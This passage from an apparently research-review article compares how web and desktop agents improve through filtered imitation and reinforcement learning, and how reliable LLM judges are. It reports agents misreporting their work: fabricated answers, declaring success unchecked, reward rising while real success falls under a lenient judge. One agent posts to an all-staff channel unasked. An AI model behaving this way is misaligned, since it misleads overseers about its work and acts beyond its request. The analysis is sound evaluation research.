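| OpenWebVoyager (2024) | Filtered imitation, three rounds | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 19.9% to 25.8% on WebVoyager |
| Pan and colleagues, iPhone (2024) | Filtered imitation, one round | Captioning model and Mixtral | Not stated in the main text | 8 to 14 of 52 tasks |
| ACuRL (2026) | Reinforcement learning, three rounds | GPT-5-mini | Rule-based checks for nearly all tasks | 31.1% to 40.7% in Impress |
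| OpenWebRL (2026) | Reinforcement learning, 140 updates | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o and o4-mini | 52.0% to 68.4% on average |

The sizes of these gains aren't comparable, since the agents, tasks and amounts of training all differ. The starting model matters a great deal. Qwen3-VL-4B, which Yang and colleagues started from, solved 52.6% of a revised set of WebVoyager tasks before they trained it. That is about twice OpenWebVoyager's final score, from a model half the size. The revision can't account for most of the difference, because it removed only 48 tasks that had become impossible, out of 643, and updated some others. OpenWebVoyager's scores are low partly because open models were weaker in 2024.

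### New tasks at the right difficulty

The gains in ACuRL don't clearly flatten over its three rounds. The average gain across the 12 agents was 4.7 points in the first round, 3.5 in the second and 4.5 in the third. Without the email client, which has only 15 test tasks, the average gains were 3.4, 3.7 and 2.9.

One likely reason is its choice of tasks. Before each round, the current agent attempts every task in the latest set eight times, and GPT-5 uses the results to write 256 new tasks for each program. If the agent succeeds on a task more than 70% of the time, GPT-5 writes a harder one. If it succeeds less than 30% of the time, GPT-5 picks out one skill the task requires and writes a simpler task around it. For success rates in between, GPT-5 writes tasks that need similar skills in a different setting. This method is close to SAGE's for websites, but with explicit thresholds. Xue and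 colleagues aim for a success rate near 50% because their form of reinforcement learning gets the most from each group of attempts at that rate.

They tested the effect in Impress, where the agent started at 31.1%:

| Training tasks | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks in every round | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |
| New tasks, difficulty not adjusted | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
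| New tasks, difficulty adjusted | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |

With the same tasks in every round, the agent peaked after the first round and then got slightly worse. Xue and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the agent learned the particular tasks and not the general skill. With new tasks each round, the score kept rising even when their difficulty wasn't adjusted, and adjusting it added about four more points by the end. OpenWebVoyager is like the middle row, since it writes new tasks every round but doesn't adjust their difficulty to the agent's ability.

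These results come from one program and apparently one training run per row, so the exact differences are weak evidence. ACuRL also let the agent take more steps with each round (15, then 20, then 25), which may have helped it keep improving on longer tasks.

Yang and colleagues adjust the difficulty after the attempts instead of before. Their agent tries each task five times. The researchers discard any group of five attempts that all get the same reward, and keep collecting until they have 48 groups with mixed rewards. The chance of a mixed group is about 10% if the agent solves the task 2% of the time, 94% if it solves it half the time, and 41% if it solves it 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on tasks the agent can solve, but not reliably. When the researchers turned this selection off, training became less stable and the agent improved more slowly.

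Discarding groups only stops very hard and very easy tasks from diluting each update. It doesn't make an impossible task possible, and the attempts still take time.

Reusing attempts also helps only up to a point. Yang and colleagues normally made two training passes over each batch of attempts. With three passes, the training reward stayed high, but the test score peaked early and then declined. With one pass, the agent learned more slowly and ended up worse than with two.

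### Filtered imitation can make an agent worse

The least encouraging result for OpenWebVoyager's method is in the appendix to OpenWebRL. Yang and colleagues continued training their imitation-trained agent on the same live websites, but with filtered imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The training rewards were competitive at first, but the success rate on test tasks fell steadily to below 30%, while reinforcement learning brought the same starting agent above 50%.

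The agent got worse even though GPT-4.1, which scored this comparison, was also the judge that had chosen the agent's training data. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitating successful attempts is not enough and that the agent needs the reinforcement learning updates.

OpenWebVoyager did improve with filtered imitation, and there are a few possible reasons for the difference:

- OpenWebVoyager's training data consists mostly of GPT-4o's demonstrations. The OpenWebRL version apparently trained on the agent's own successes alone, so nothing held it near its starting skills.
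- OpenWebVoyager takes at most one trajectory from each task. The OpenWebRL version may have kept every success in a group of five, which would tilt its training data towards easy tasks.
- OpenWebVoyager ran three rounds. OpenWebRL updates its agent dozens of times, which leaves more time for a small problem to grow.

Nobody has tested these explanations. The filtered imitation run didn't select mixed groups, so some of reinforcement learning's advantage may come from better-chosen tasks. Still, given this result, it is risky to assume that OpenWebVoyager would have kept improving if He and colleagues had run ten rounds instead of three.

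Reinforcement learning may also extend what the agent can do, which OpenWebVoyager's later training seemed to do very little. Yang and colleagues gave each agent up to four attempts at every test task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The final agent solved over 90% this way, and it did better than the imitation-trained agent on all three test sets. (Four attempts also give the judge four chances to accept a failure, so the 90% is probably too high.)

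Training the agent on more demonstrations at the start didn't prevent a plateau. When Yang and colleagues used 1,900 demonstrations instead of about 400, the agent started out relatively strong, but its improvement soon levelled off and it finished below the agent trained on fewer. They suspect that heavy imitation makes an agent less able to change later. The larger set was also less carefully selected, which could explain the result instead.

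### How much the filter itself contributes

Pan and colleagues, unlike He and colleagues, report a comparison with an agent trained on all its own attempts, accepted or not. Their iPhone results suggested that filtering the attempts improves the agent more than extra practice alone. Their Android experiment gives a better estimate of how much more, because they used more test tasks and repeated the training three times.

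Before training, the agent solved 15 of 96 test tasks. Training on all its own attempts raised this to 18.9 on average, and training only on the steps the judge approved raised it to 26.0. So about four of the 11 extra tasks came from training without the judge's verdicts, and seven came from filtering with them. Results varied by only about one task between training runs, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference. But the test is small, and a different set of 96 tasks could give a noticeably different gap.

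This filter works on single steps. The judge marks each step as completing the task, making progress or not helping, and the agent trains on the first two kinds. The agent can therefore learn from the good steps in a failed attempt, even on a task it never solves. OpenWebVoyager's filter discards those steps. But judging single steps gives the judge many more decisions to get right. When people checked 50 of the step verdicts from the iPhone experiment, they agreed with 43.

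Even with an answer key, a filter doesn't guarantee that the accepted attempts are good training data. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes a test of this in which GLM-4.6, a large open model, worked as a coding agent on tasks taken from the history of public software projects. GLM-4.6 also judged the results by comparing each code change with the one the project's developers had adopted. It could send an attempt back with comments up to three times, and the researchers discarded any that still scored below 0.8. The judge was no stronger than the agent, but it had the right answer, as in STaR, which GPT-4o doesn't have on a live website.

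The outcome depended heavily on the tasks:

| Training data for GLM-4.6 | Examples | Average over six benchmarks | SWE-bench (fixing real software bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.441 | 0.608 |
| Separate code changes | 2,786 | 0.315 | 0.166 |
| Changes in order of date | 600 | 0.425 | 0.616 |
| Linked changes that build on each other | 239 | 0.475 | 0.632 |

The model improved a little when trained on 239 attempts at linked changes. About four fifths of the rise in its average score came from two of the six benchmarks. When trained on 2,786 attempts at separate changes, the same model lost nearly three quarters of its score on SWE-bench, although these attempts apparently went through the same filter.

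*daVinci-Agency* attributes the difference to what the tasks teach. Unlike a single change, a chain of linked changes requires the model to plan, stay consistent and repair earlier mistakes. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the model became so much worse after training on its own accepted work. Another possibility is that the model lost other skills because twelve times as many examples meant many more updates.

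### What the remaining failures look like

Some failures are outside the agent's control. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by their finished agent and attributed 51 to problems with access or the environment, such as websites that block automated visitors. Another 27 came from poor reasoning or losing track of the task's conditions, 13 from misreading or misusing the page, and nine from badly defined tasks or the judge. If the same proportions hold across their test sets, an agent that never made a mistake would still fail about 16% of the tasks. As agents approach that limit, their scores will flatten whatever the training method.

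Desktop programs don't block visitors, so most failures there come from the agent's own mistakes. Xue and colleagues reviewed their best agent's failures and found that the largest group (37%) came from not knowing the program well enough or planning badly. In 30%, the agent declared success without checking the result. In about another 12%, it kept repeating the same action with no effect.

Repetition is a particular problem for a loop that relies on retries, because five tries are hardly better than one if the agent gets stuck in the same way each time. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) study repetition directly in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*. By "stagnation" they mean going in circles within one attempt, not gains that shrink from round to round. They trained eight small models to imitate GPT-4.1 on maths problems and on questions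 that require web searches. The small models repeated themselves much more than GPT-4.1 did, especially the smallest ones and late in an attempt.

Their remedy, ProD, makes use of the small model's own attempts, including the failures:

1. The small model attempts a question that GPT-4.1 has already answered correctly.
2. A formula measures how closely each turn resembles an earlier turn in the same attempt, and compares the average with GPT-4.1's.
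3. Training makes GPT-4.1's attempt likelier relative to the small model's. The push is stronger if the small model repeated itself more than GPT-4.1 did, and stronger again if it got the answer wrong.

This raised accuracy over plain imitation by an average of 4.7 points on the kinds of question the models had trained on and 4.9 points on other kinds. The agents also needed 12% fewer turns. Cao and colleagues report that ProD outperforms filtered imitation too. A second round further improved results on maths problems for models that still repeated themselves a lot after the first.

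Measuring repetition doesn't require a judge, which makes it attractive for websites where verdicts are unreliable. In tests on three of the models, Cao and colleagues set the strength of the push by repetition alone, ignoring whether the small model's answer was right, and kept more than 80% of the improvement over plain imitation. But ProD still needs a correct attempt by GPT-4.1 for every question, and a known answer to confirm that it is correct, so it can't help with a task that GPT-4.1 has never solved.

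## Does the judge have to be stronger than the agent?

The judge doesn't have to be better than the agent at using websites. In the most direct test, a judge that completed only 7.5% of the test tasks itself helped raise an agent's success rate from 18.0% to 23.1%. A judge only has to recognise when the agent has succeeded, whereas GPT-4.1 in ProD has to solve each question first. Whether a judge can recognise success depends on the task and on the evidence it sees.

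### The argument, premise by premise

Filtered imitation works if three things are true:

1. The agent sometimes succeeds.
2. The judge accepts successful attempts more often than failed ones.
3. Training on the accepted attempts makes the agent behave more like them.

Some initial training on demonstrations is usually enough for an agent to succeed sometimes. Training on accepted attempts usually improves the agent, although the one that Yang and colleagues trained this way got worse. The requirement that depends on the judge is that it can tell successes from failures.

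Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much better a model's accepted outputs are than its outputs in general. For a single task and a yes-or-no verdict, it works out as

gap = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b) − s

where

- s is the agent's chance of success on one attempt;
- a is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts;
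- b is the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts.

The judge's precision is the fraction of the attempts it accepts that are successes. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 8 successes and 9 failures, so its precision is 47%, and the gap between its precision and the agent's success rate is 37 points. If it also accepted 80% of failures, its precision would be 10% and the gap would be zero.

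The gap is positive whenever a is larger than b. The judge's own ability to do the task isn't in the formula, so it matters only if it affects a or b. But the training set can be very poor even when the gap is positive. If the judge accepted 50% of successes and 30% of failures, the gap would be about 6 points, and 84% of the accepted attempts would be failures.

In practice, a more capable model tends to be a better judge. Song and colleagues had language models of different sizes check one another's answers. Checking helped more when the checker was larger, and less when the model giving the answers was larger, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. When a small model checked a larger one, the checking sometimes didn't help. This suggests that a weak judge is most useful for a weak agent, and that any fixed judge becomes less useful as the agent improves.

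### When checking is easier than doing

To put a particular product in an online shopping basket, an agent has to find the product among the search results, open its page and press the right button. To check the result, a judge only has to look at a screenshot of the basket. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, use this example to explain why a model might judge well and browse badly. (The first author is not the Zhou of *WebArena*.)

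Now suppose the task is to find the cheapest four-star hotel in Rome for a given weekend. The last screenshot shows a four-star hotel and its price, and both match the agent's answer. But the judge would have to repeat the search to know that no other four-star hotel is cheaper. If the agent had sorted the results by price, a screenshot of the top of the list would be enough. So how easy an attempt is to check depends partly on how the agent did the task.

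Sometimes the screenshots don't contain the evidence a judge needs. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation. The judge has to see every slide to confirm that the agent succeeded, because a single slide without notes means it failed. If the agent didn't open them all, even a judge that reads screenshots perfectly can't give a reliable verdict.

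Checking an answer can be easier than finding one and still be too hard for a model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) connects the idea that checking is easier to computational complexity theory, in which some problems, such as sudoku, take far more computation to solve than to check. Song and colleagues gave language models 288 small sudoku puzzles and had each model check its own answers. Among the Qwen-2 models, the one with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the answers it accepted raised this by 17 percentage points. For the models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, the gain was about zero, because they were too poor at both solving and checking to benefit from the difference in difficulty.

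On trivia questions, which test facts the model has to remember, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point for every Qwen-2 model in their main comparison. They suggest that a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout the training. The models learned to tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could give the right answer themselves, but this difference usually disappeared with more training. When the researchers later changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one as correct too. The two results are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas the models in the trivia test had to catch their own mistakes.

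A web judge can avoid much of this problem by reading the answer from a screenshot instead of remembering it. If the screenshots don't show the answer, the judge has to reject the attempt or rely on its memory, which may be out of date.

### PAE: a judge that could barely browse

In PAE, one model both invents the tasks and judges the attempts. It writes all the tasks before the practice starts, and steps 2 to 4 then repeat in every round:

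1. The model writes tasks for a website, 25 at a time, usually from little more than the site's name. Each task should take three to seven steps without signing in, and its outcome should be clear from the last three screenshots and the answer.
2. The agent attempts the tasks, with at most ten steps for each. It is a version of LLaVA-1.6, an open model that takes images and text, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. It sees a screenshot with numbered elements and writes out its reasoning before every action.
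3. The model judges each attempt from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. Its instructions warn that the agent may well have made the answer up, and tell it to reject anything the screenshots don't confirm.
4. The agent trains on the accepted attempts by filtered imitation.

Requiring the outcome to be clear from three screenshots makes checking easier by design, but it also gives the agent little practice on tasks like the hotel search. The scale is much larger than OpenWebVoyager's, with 100,000 proposed tasks for the live websites and 4,096 attempts per round.

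A model that writes tasks from little more than a website's name can propose ones that are impossible on that site. Given OpenStreetMap's name and three hand-written examples, the model proposed finding a cinema's current showtimes, which the site doesn't list. Giving it ten screenshots of each site made the map tasks more realistic, but the trained agent's score on the map tests rose only from 19.5% to 21.7%.

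*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, advises against letting the training judge also give the final score. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by testing on WebArena Easy, where programs check the results. The benchmark has 108 map tasks from the original WebArena, 50 simplified tasks for a forum, and 50 for a shop. They simplified the forum and shop tasks because the starting agent had solved only 1.4% of the original forum tasks and 5.8% of the original shop tasks. About half of those successes were false, because the agent had guessed "no" or "N/A" on tasks that happened to be impossible.

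Three models each served as proposer and judge in training the 7-billion-parameter agent: Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and two open models, Qwen2-VL-72B (72 billion parameters) and Qwen2-VL-7B (7 billion).

| Proposer and judge | Its own score as an agent | Trained agent: map | Forum | Shop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | – | 15.2% | 16.8% | 25.4% | 18.0% |
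| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.0% | 19.5% | 21.1% | 42.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 23.9% | 17.9% | 30.6% | 39.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.5% | 20.2% | 25.0% | 28.6% | 23.1% |

The paper's text gives the improvement with Claude as 10.8 points in one place, but the table shows 6.6. The 10.8 figure is probably an error, since it is exactly what the 34-billion-parameter agent gained on the WebVoyager tasks.

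Qwen2-VL-7B was much worse than the starting agent at the tasks, yet training on its verdicts raised the agent's score by 5.1 points. Claude 3 Sonnet was nearly five times as good at the tasks as Qwen2-VL-7B, but using it as proposer and judge added only another 1.5 points.

With 208 tasks, however, luck alone can produce a difference of about eight points, so none of these gains is conclusive. Each score is a running average over the training rounds, which should remove some of the noise. On 557 WebVoyager tasks, which use live websites, the agent went from 14.9% to 21.7% with Qwen2-VL-7B as proposer and judge, a difference too large to be luck. Qwen2-VL-7B itself scored 1.4% on these tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet graded this test, so the judge that chose the training data didn't grade the result.

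The agent also improved on 85 websites it had never practised on, from 9.1% to 13.7% with Qwen2-VL-7B and to 16.3% with Claude. OpenWebVoyager showed little sign of such transfer, perhaps because it practised on far fewer tasks.

Zhou and colleagues tested the weak judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, as an agent without any web training, while the starting agent had learned from thousands of demonstrations, so the judge's low score may be misleading. Before those demonstrations, the starting agent's base model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, scored 0% on the same tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B is newer and the same size, and may well be better at reading screenshots. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can be useful without knowing how to operate websites, but not that it can be useful when it is less capable than the agent in every respect.

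Each model also wrote the tasks, so Qwen2-VL-7B could have made up for worse verdicts by proposing more suitable tasks. Zhou and colleagues also list as a limitation that open models were too unreliable to serve as judges and that they had to use commercial ones. This contradicts their results with the Qwen models, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

**Agreement with people.** Zhou and colleagues had five PhD students review 200 randomly chosen attempts for each method they compared. The students saw every screenshot and action, and disagreed with Claude 3 Sonnet's verdict on 8.6% of attempts. The students' success rate for each method differed from Claude's by only 1.7% on average, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected attempts partly cancel out.

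The judge's errors don't cancel out in training. Suppose 22 of 100 attempts succeed and the judge's errors are evenly split, with 4.3 failures wrongly accepted and 4.3 successes wrongly rejected. The measured success rate is still 22%, but about a fifth of the attempts the judge accepts for training are failures. The real split could be better or worse. The study also doesn't cover the Qwen judges, whose verdicts produced the most surprising result.

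### Why judging each step or writing code did worse

PAE's judge gives each attempt one verdict, based on its outcome. Zhou and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using Claude 3 Sonnet, again on WebArena Easy.

In one version, Claude decided whether each step brought the agent closer to its goal, and the agent imitated every step that Claude approved. This made the agent worse than before. Claude made up more details when it judged steps than when it judged outcomes, and it was too generous.

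One reason may be that judging a step is much closer to doing the task than judging the final result is, so the judge no longer has an easier job than the agent. Claude only has to look at the basket to see whether a product is in it, but to decide whether opening a certain menu was a good idea, it has to know where the menu leads and what the alternatives were.

This result conflicts with the iPhone experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which training on approved steps improved the agent. The studies used different judges and environments, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. But PAE's failed version shows that practice isn't enough with just any filter, since the generous judge didn't help.

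In the other version, Claude wrote a short program to check each task, after seeing three of WebArena's checks as examples. A program might test whether the agent finished at a particular web address. Claude often invented addresses that didn't exist, which made most of the tasks impossible to pass. The agent did worse than it did with outcome verdicts.

Claude had to write the program without knowing how the website recorded a success. A judge that sees the final page doesn't need that information, because it can recognise a correct result however the site presents it.

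### How much is self-improvement and how much is copying?

The agents in PAE and OpenWebVoyager both started by imitating a stronger model, and most of their final performance comes from that stage. Imitating Claude 3 Sonnet took PAE's 7-billion-parameter agent from 0% to 14.9% on the WebVoyager tasks, two thirds of the 22.3% it reached after practising with Claude as the judge. PAE's larger agent went from 0.9% to 22.2% by imitation and then to 33.0% with practice. OpenWebVoyager's agent got 19.9 of its final 25.8 points from imitation.

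Still, the part of the improvement that came from practice doesn't seem to be copied from the judge. The judge's verdict doesn't include any actions to imitate, so the agent can learn only from actions it has already taken. A strong judge could pass on some of its skill by favouring attempts that resemble its own, but Qwen2-VL-7B had very little browsing skill to pass on. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gains come from models being better at judging than at acting, and the similar results with strong and weak judges support this.

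PAE's results are also easier to interpret than OpenWebVoyager's, because PAE apparently trained only on the agent's own accepted attempts after the first stage, while OpenWebVoyager kept GPT-4o's demonstrations in every round's training data. PAE's agents improved even though nothing held them near their starting skills. This counts against one possible explanation for why filtered imitation failed in OpenWebRL, that it lacked such a constraint.

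**Poor demonstrations may inflate the gain.** Zhou and colleagues collected 11,220 attempts by Claude 3 Sonnet for the imitation stage and used all of them, although Claude itself judged only 25% successful. The agent therefore trained on about 8,400 failures, and some of its later improvement may have come from undoing what it learned from them.

Their analysis of failures fits that idea. The smaller agent often gave answers that looked right but had no basis in the screenshots, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the agent imitating the form of the demonstrations. After practice, the rate of these invented answers fell from 37% to 23%. The larger agent improved mainly in basic skills, such as knowing which button to press. Lacking those skills caused 21% of its errors after practice, down from 45%, which looks more like learning to use websites.

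Filtering the demonstrations might have achieved part of this without any practice. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's attempts at web tasks. The smaller model succeeded on 41.5% of 381 WebArena tasks when trained on the 2,322 attempts that a judge accepted, and on 37.0% when trained on all 2,999. The 17-task difference could be luck, but it suggests that a judge's verdicts are useful when a model copies a stronger one, as well as when it practices. Zhou and colleagues didn't test an agent that started from filtered demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much practice would have improved one.

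OpenWebVoyager compared extra practice with extra demonstrations more directly by adding trajectories for hard websites in its third round. One version added more of the agent's own successes, and the other added trajectories by GPT-4o.

| Extra trajectories for hard websites | WebVoyager (643 tasks) | Mind2Web, familiar sites (112 tasks) | Mind2Web, unseen sites (106 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 19.6% | 10.4% |
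| The agent's own | 25.5% | 16.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o's | 27.4% | 20.5% | 16.0% |

On websites the agent had trained on, GPT-4o's trajectories gave slightly better results than the agent's own. This would be expected if the agent had run out of things to learn from its own attempts, since GPT-4o's trajectories can include solutions the agent has never found. On unseen websites, the agent's own trajectories did slightly better, and training on either set improved on the original agent. Nearly all of that improvement was on travel sites, where the agent solved 3 of 43 tasks without extra trajectories, 11 with its own and 10 with GPT-4o's.

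None of these differences is clearly larger than chance could produce. On the WebVoyager tasks, the results from the two kinds of extra data differ by 12 tasks out of 643. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for going back to demonstrations, though the idea makes sense for tasks the agent can't do at all.

### Newer tests with small judges

PAE's models date from 2024, and later work has tried judges that are closer to the agent in size, or identical to it.

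Wang and colleagues ran a same-size test on desktop tasks. The agent and the judge both started as Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The judge turns each task into a list of conditions and marks each one as met, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved, it can send a separate model to look for evidence on the agent's computer. (It did so in only about 6% of cases while the agent was training, so it usually relied on what it already had.)

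Before training, the agent solved 123 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, according to rule-based checks. After reinforcement learning with the untrained judge, it solved 128, and with a judge that had first been trained, it solved 132. The gain of five tasks with the untrained judge could easily be luck, so it only weakly supports the idea that a model can judge an agent as strong as itself.

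A larger judge wouldn't necessarily have done better. Averaged over desktop, phone and web tests, the untrained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the rule-based checks 69.6% of the time, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 agreed 68.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that a judge's ability to identify what to check matters more than its size. But on desktop tasks, the only kind they used to train the agent, GPT-5.4 did much better than the small judge, at 81.9% compared with 73.7%. Very small judges were clearly worse, and an untrained one with about a billion parameters averaged 50.5%.

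A judge can be larger than the agent and still not be good enough, as OpenWebRL shows most clearly. When Yang and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B to judge their 4-billion-parameter agent, the training reward rose while the agent's actual success rate fell. After they trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts, the agent averaged 68.3% on the three test sets, compared with 68.4% when GPT-4.1 itself was the judge.

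In the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the agent judges its own attempts at tasks that have no reference answer or program to check them. It reads the history of the attempt and the last five screenshots, then scores its success. Its developers first trained it on data annotated for this role. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on Online-Mind2Web from 83.7% to 88.2%. Other training tasks had programs or reference answers to check them, so the gain can't be attributed to self-judgment alone.

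Self-judgement is less reliable without such preparation. *S3Gym* (2026) had language models play seven text-based games, including chess and Minesweeper, and estimate the value of each move as they made it, without seeing the true scores during practice. Training on this experience produced large gains in some games and severe losses in others. Models that could recognise good moves didn't always improve, because they still had to turn those moves into a strategy that worked in new situations.

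## How often is the judge wrong, and in which direction?

In each of the two large tests that include GPT-4o, one from 2025 and one from 2026, about 30% of the attempts it accepted were failures. In both tests, it wrongly accepted more attempts than it wrongly rejected. Some newer judges make the opposite error more often, rejecting many successful attempts. A wrong rejection leaves a good example out of the training set, while a wrong acceptance adds a bad one.

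### Web tasks in 2025

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories by agents built on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks came from five test sets, including WebArena, its more visual version VisualWebArena, and WorkArena, which uses workplace software. Six experts labelled the trajectories. On a sample that two experts reviewed, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

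Lù and colleagues then ran 12 judges on the same trajectories. None reached a precision of 70%. GPT-4o came closest, with 69.8% when given the accessibility tree of the final page and 68.1% when given a screenshot. With the accessibility tree, for every 100 real successes, it accepted 83 and rejected 17, and it also accepted about 36 failures.

The judge's precision was 94.6% on WorkArena's basic tasks but 63.0% on VisualWebArena. A judge tested on one kind of task may therefore do much worse on another.

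Besides success, the experts marked whether the agent did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, such as buying several products when the user asked for one. They also marked whether it repeated actions without making progress, such as clicking a disabled button over and over. Both matter for filtered imitation, which copies every step of an accepted attempt.

Judges were very bad at spotting side effects. GPT-4o mini's flags for them were right only about 7% of the time. Its flags for repetition were right 78–93% of the time, depending on its input, but it missed 41–83% of repetitive trajectories. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which reuses 292 of these trajectories, newer judges all detected repetition reliably but still struggled with side effects. Only 19 of the 292 trajectories had side effects, so the exact side-effect scores mean little.

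### Four platforms in 2026

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 new trajectories from websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. The agents ran on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models and took up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each trajectory independently. All three agreed on 75%, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

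Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions for the whole attempt, along with the last five screenshots. The table shows six of the 27 judges.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Correct on the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.1% | 93.8% | 80.2% | 56.3% |
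| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 99.8% | 59.9% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o rejected about 14 of the 440 successes and accepted about 179 of the 579 failures. Its precision was therefore about 70%, almost the same as in AgentRewardBench. The match is partly a coincidence, because precision also depends on how often the agents succeed.

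In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues tried Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without extra training. It caught only 60% of failures, and the training reward rose while the agent's real success rate fell.

The hard subset has 284 trajectories, mostly ones that the human annotators disagreed about. Seven in ten are failures, so a judge that rejected everything would score about 70%, as well as the best judge did. GPT-4o caught only 17% of the failures. Sun and colleagues picked these cases because they were difficult, so the scores don't show how a judge would do on ordinary attempts. But a judge with nearly 90% accuracy can evidently be close to useless on the cases where a verdict is most needed.

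Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and among the strongest judges about two to one. Two thirds of all errors were acceptances of attempts that had stopped short of the goal, the most common mistake. GPT-5.2 rejected about 119 successes and accepted only about 45 failures, according to Sun and colleagues' own table, so they can't be right that this was the leading error of every judge, at no less than 48% of its mistakes.

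### Newer tests give a less uniform picture

Three tests from August to November 2026 suggest that the direction of a judge's errors depends on the model, its instructions and the information it is given.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 attempts at phone tasks that people had labeled. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. A simple method that showed the model 48 screenshots from across the attempt matched or nearly matched more elaborate ones.

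When the judge was GPT-5-mini, at least four of five judging methods got 48 cases wrong. Of these, 30 were wrong rejections, often because the judge had relied too much on the final screenshot and missed something the agent had completed earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78 such cases, and 71 were wrong acceptances. That judge tended to overlook a condition, such as that a car park had to be the *nearest* one, or to accept a partly finished task.

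GPT-5-mini looks strict here, but in OSReward it made about four wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ACuRL's judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, on AgentRewardBench and again found it strict. It had a precision of 75.2% but accepted only 53.6% of the real successes. So whether a model is lenient or strict depends on how it is used.

*AgentRewardBench*'s finding that no judge reaches 70% precision is out of date. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the general-purpose language models that served as judges had precision between 77% and 89%, but they accepted only 35–65% of successes. Kev-4B, a small model made for quick decisions, accepted 88% of successes with a precision of 65%. None of these judges saw screenshots.

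For filtered imitation, a strict judge may be better even if it is less accurate overall, as long as the agent succeeds often enough to make up for the successes the judge rejects. OpenWebVoyager's agent had only 152 accepted attempts in its first round. If a stricter judge had rejected half of them, the agent would have had 76 to learn from.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the new tests and comes from some of the same researchers as AgentRewardBench. It used recordings of people, not agents, doing long tasks on a desktop. An annotator wrote two similar instructions and recorded both tasks. Swapping the instructions then produced attempts that looked finished but did the wrong thing. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the file.

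The test has 1,373 cases, of which 523 pair a recording with its own instruction and 850 pair it with the other instruction. The median length is 121 steps. On the harder 528, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching through the recording. It accepted 71.8% of successes and caught 90.0% of failures, so it was stricter than in OSReward. Several open models instead erred toward accepting failures. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reading the recording directly, accepted 95.2% of successes and caught 43.9% of failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen models, because a Qwen was one of the three models that decided which cases were hard. On the easier cases, the same judge averaged 92.7% over successes and failures.

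Side effects were again the hardest failures for judges to identify. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted one attempt that completed the requested project update but also posted a message to an all-staff channel without being asked.

Judges do much better when someone has already worked out what to check. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a Qwen model judged whether agents had passed 518 intermediate checkpoints in 100 desktop tasks. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.87 for the checkpoints and 0.83 for final verdicts, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4V in WebVoyager. It wrongly accepted results mainly when an action appeared from the history to have worked but another window hid the actual result.

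### Why judges accept failed attempts

Sun and colleagues traced the leniency to the agent's own account of what it did. They changed one part of the judge's input at a time and measured the effect:

- Without the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, and 22.7% of verdicts changed.
- Without the reasoning but with the actions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, and 11.6% of verdicts changed.
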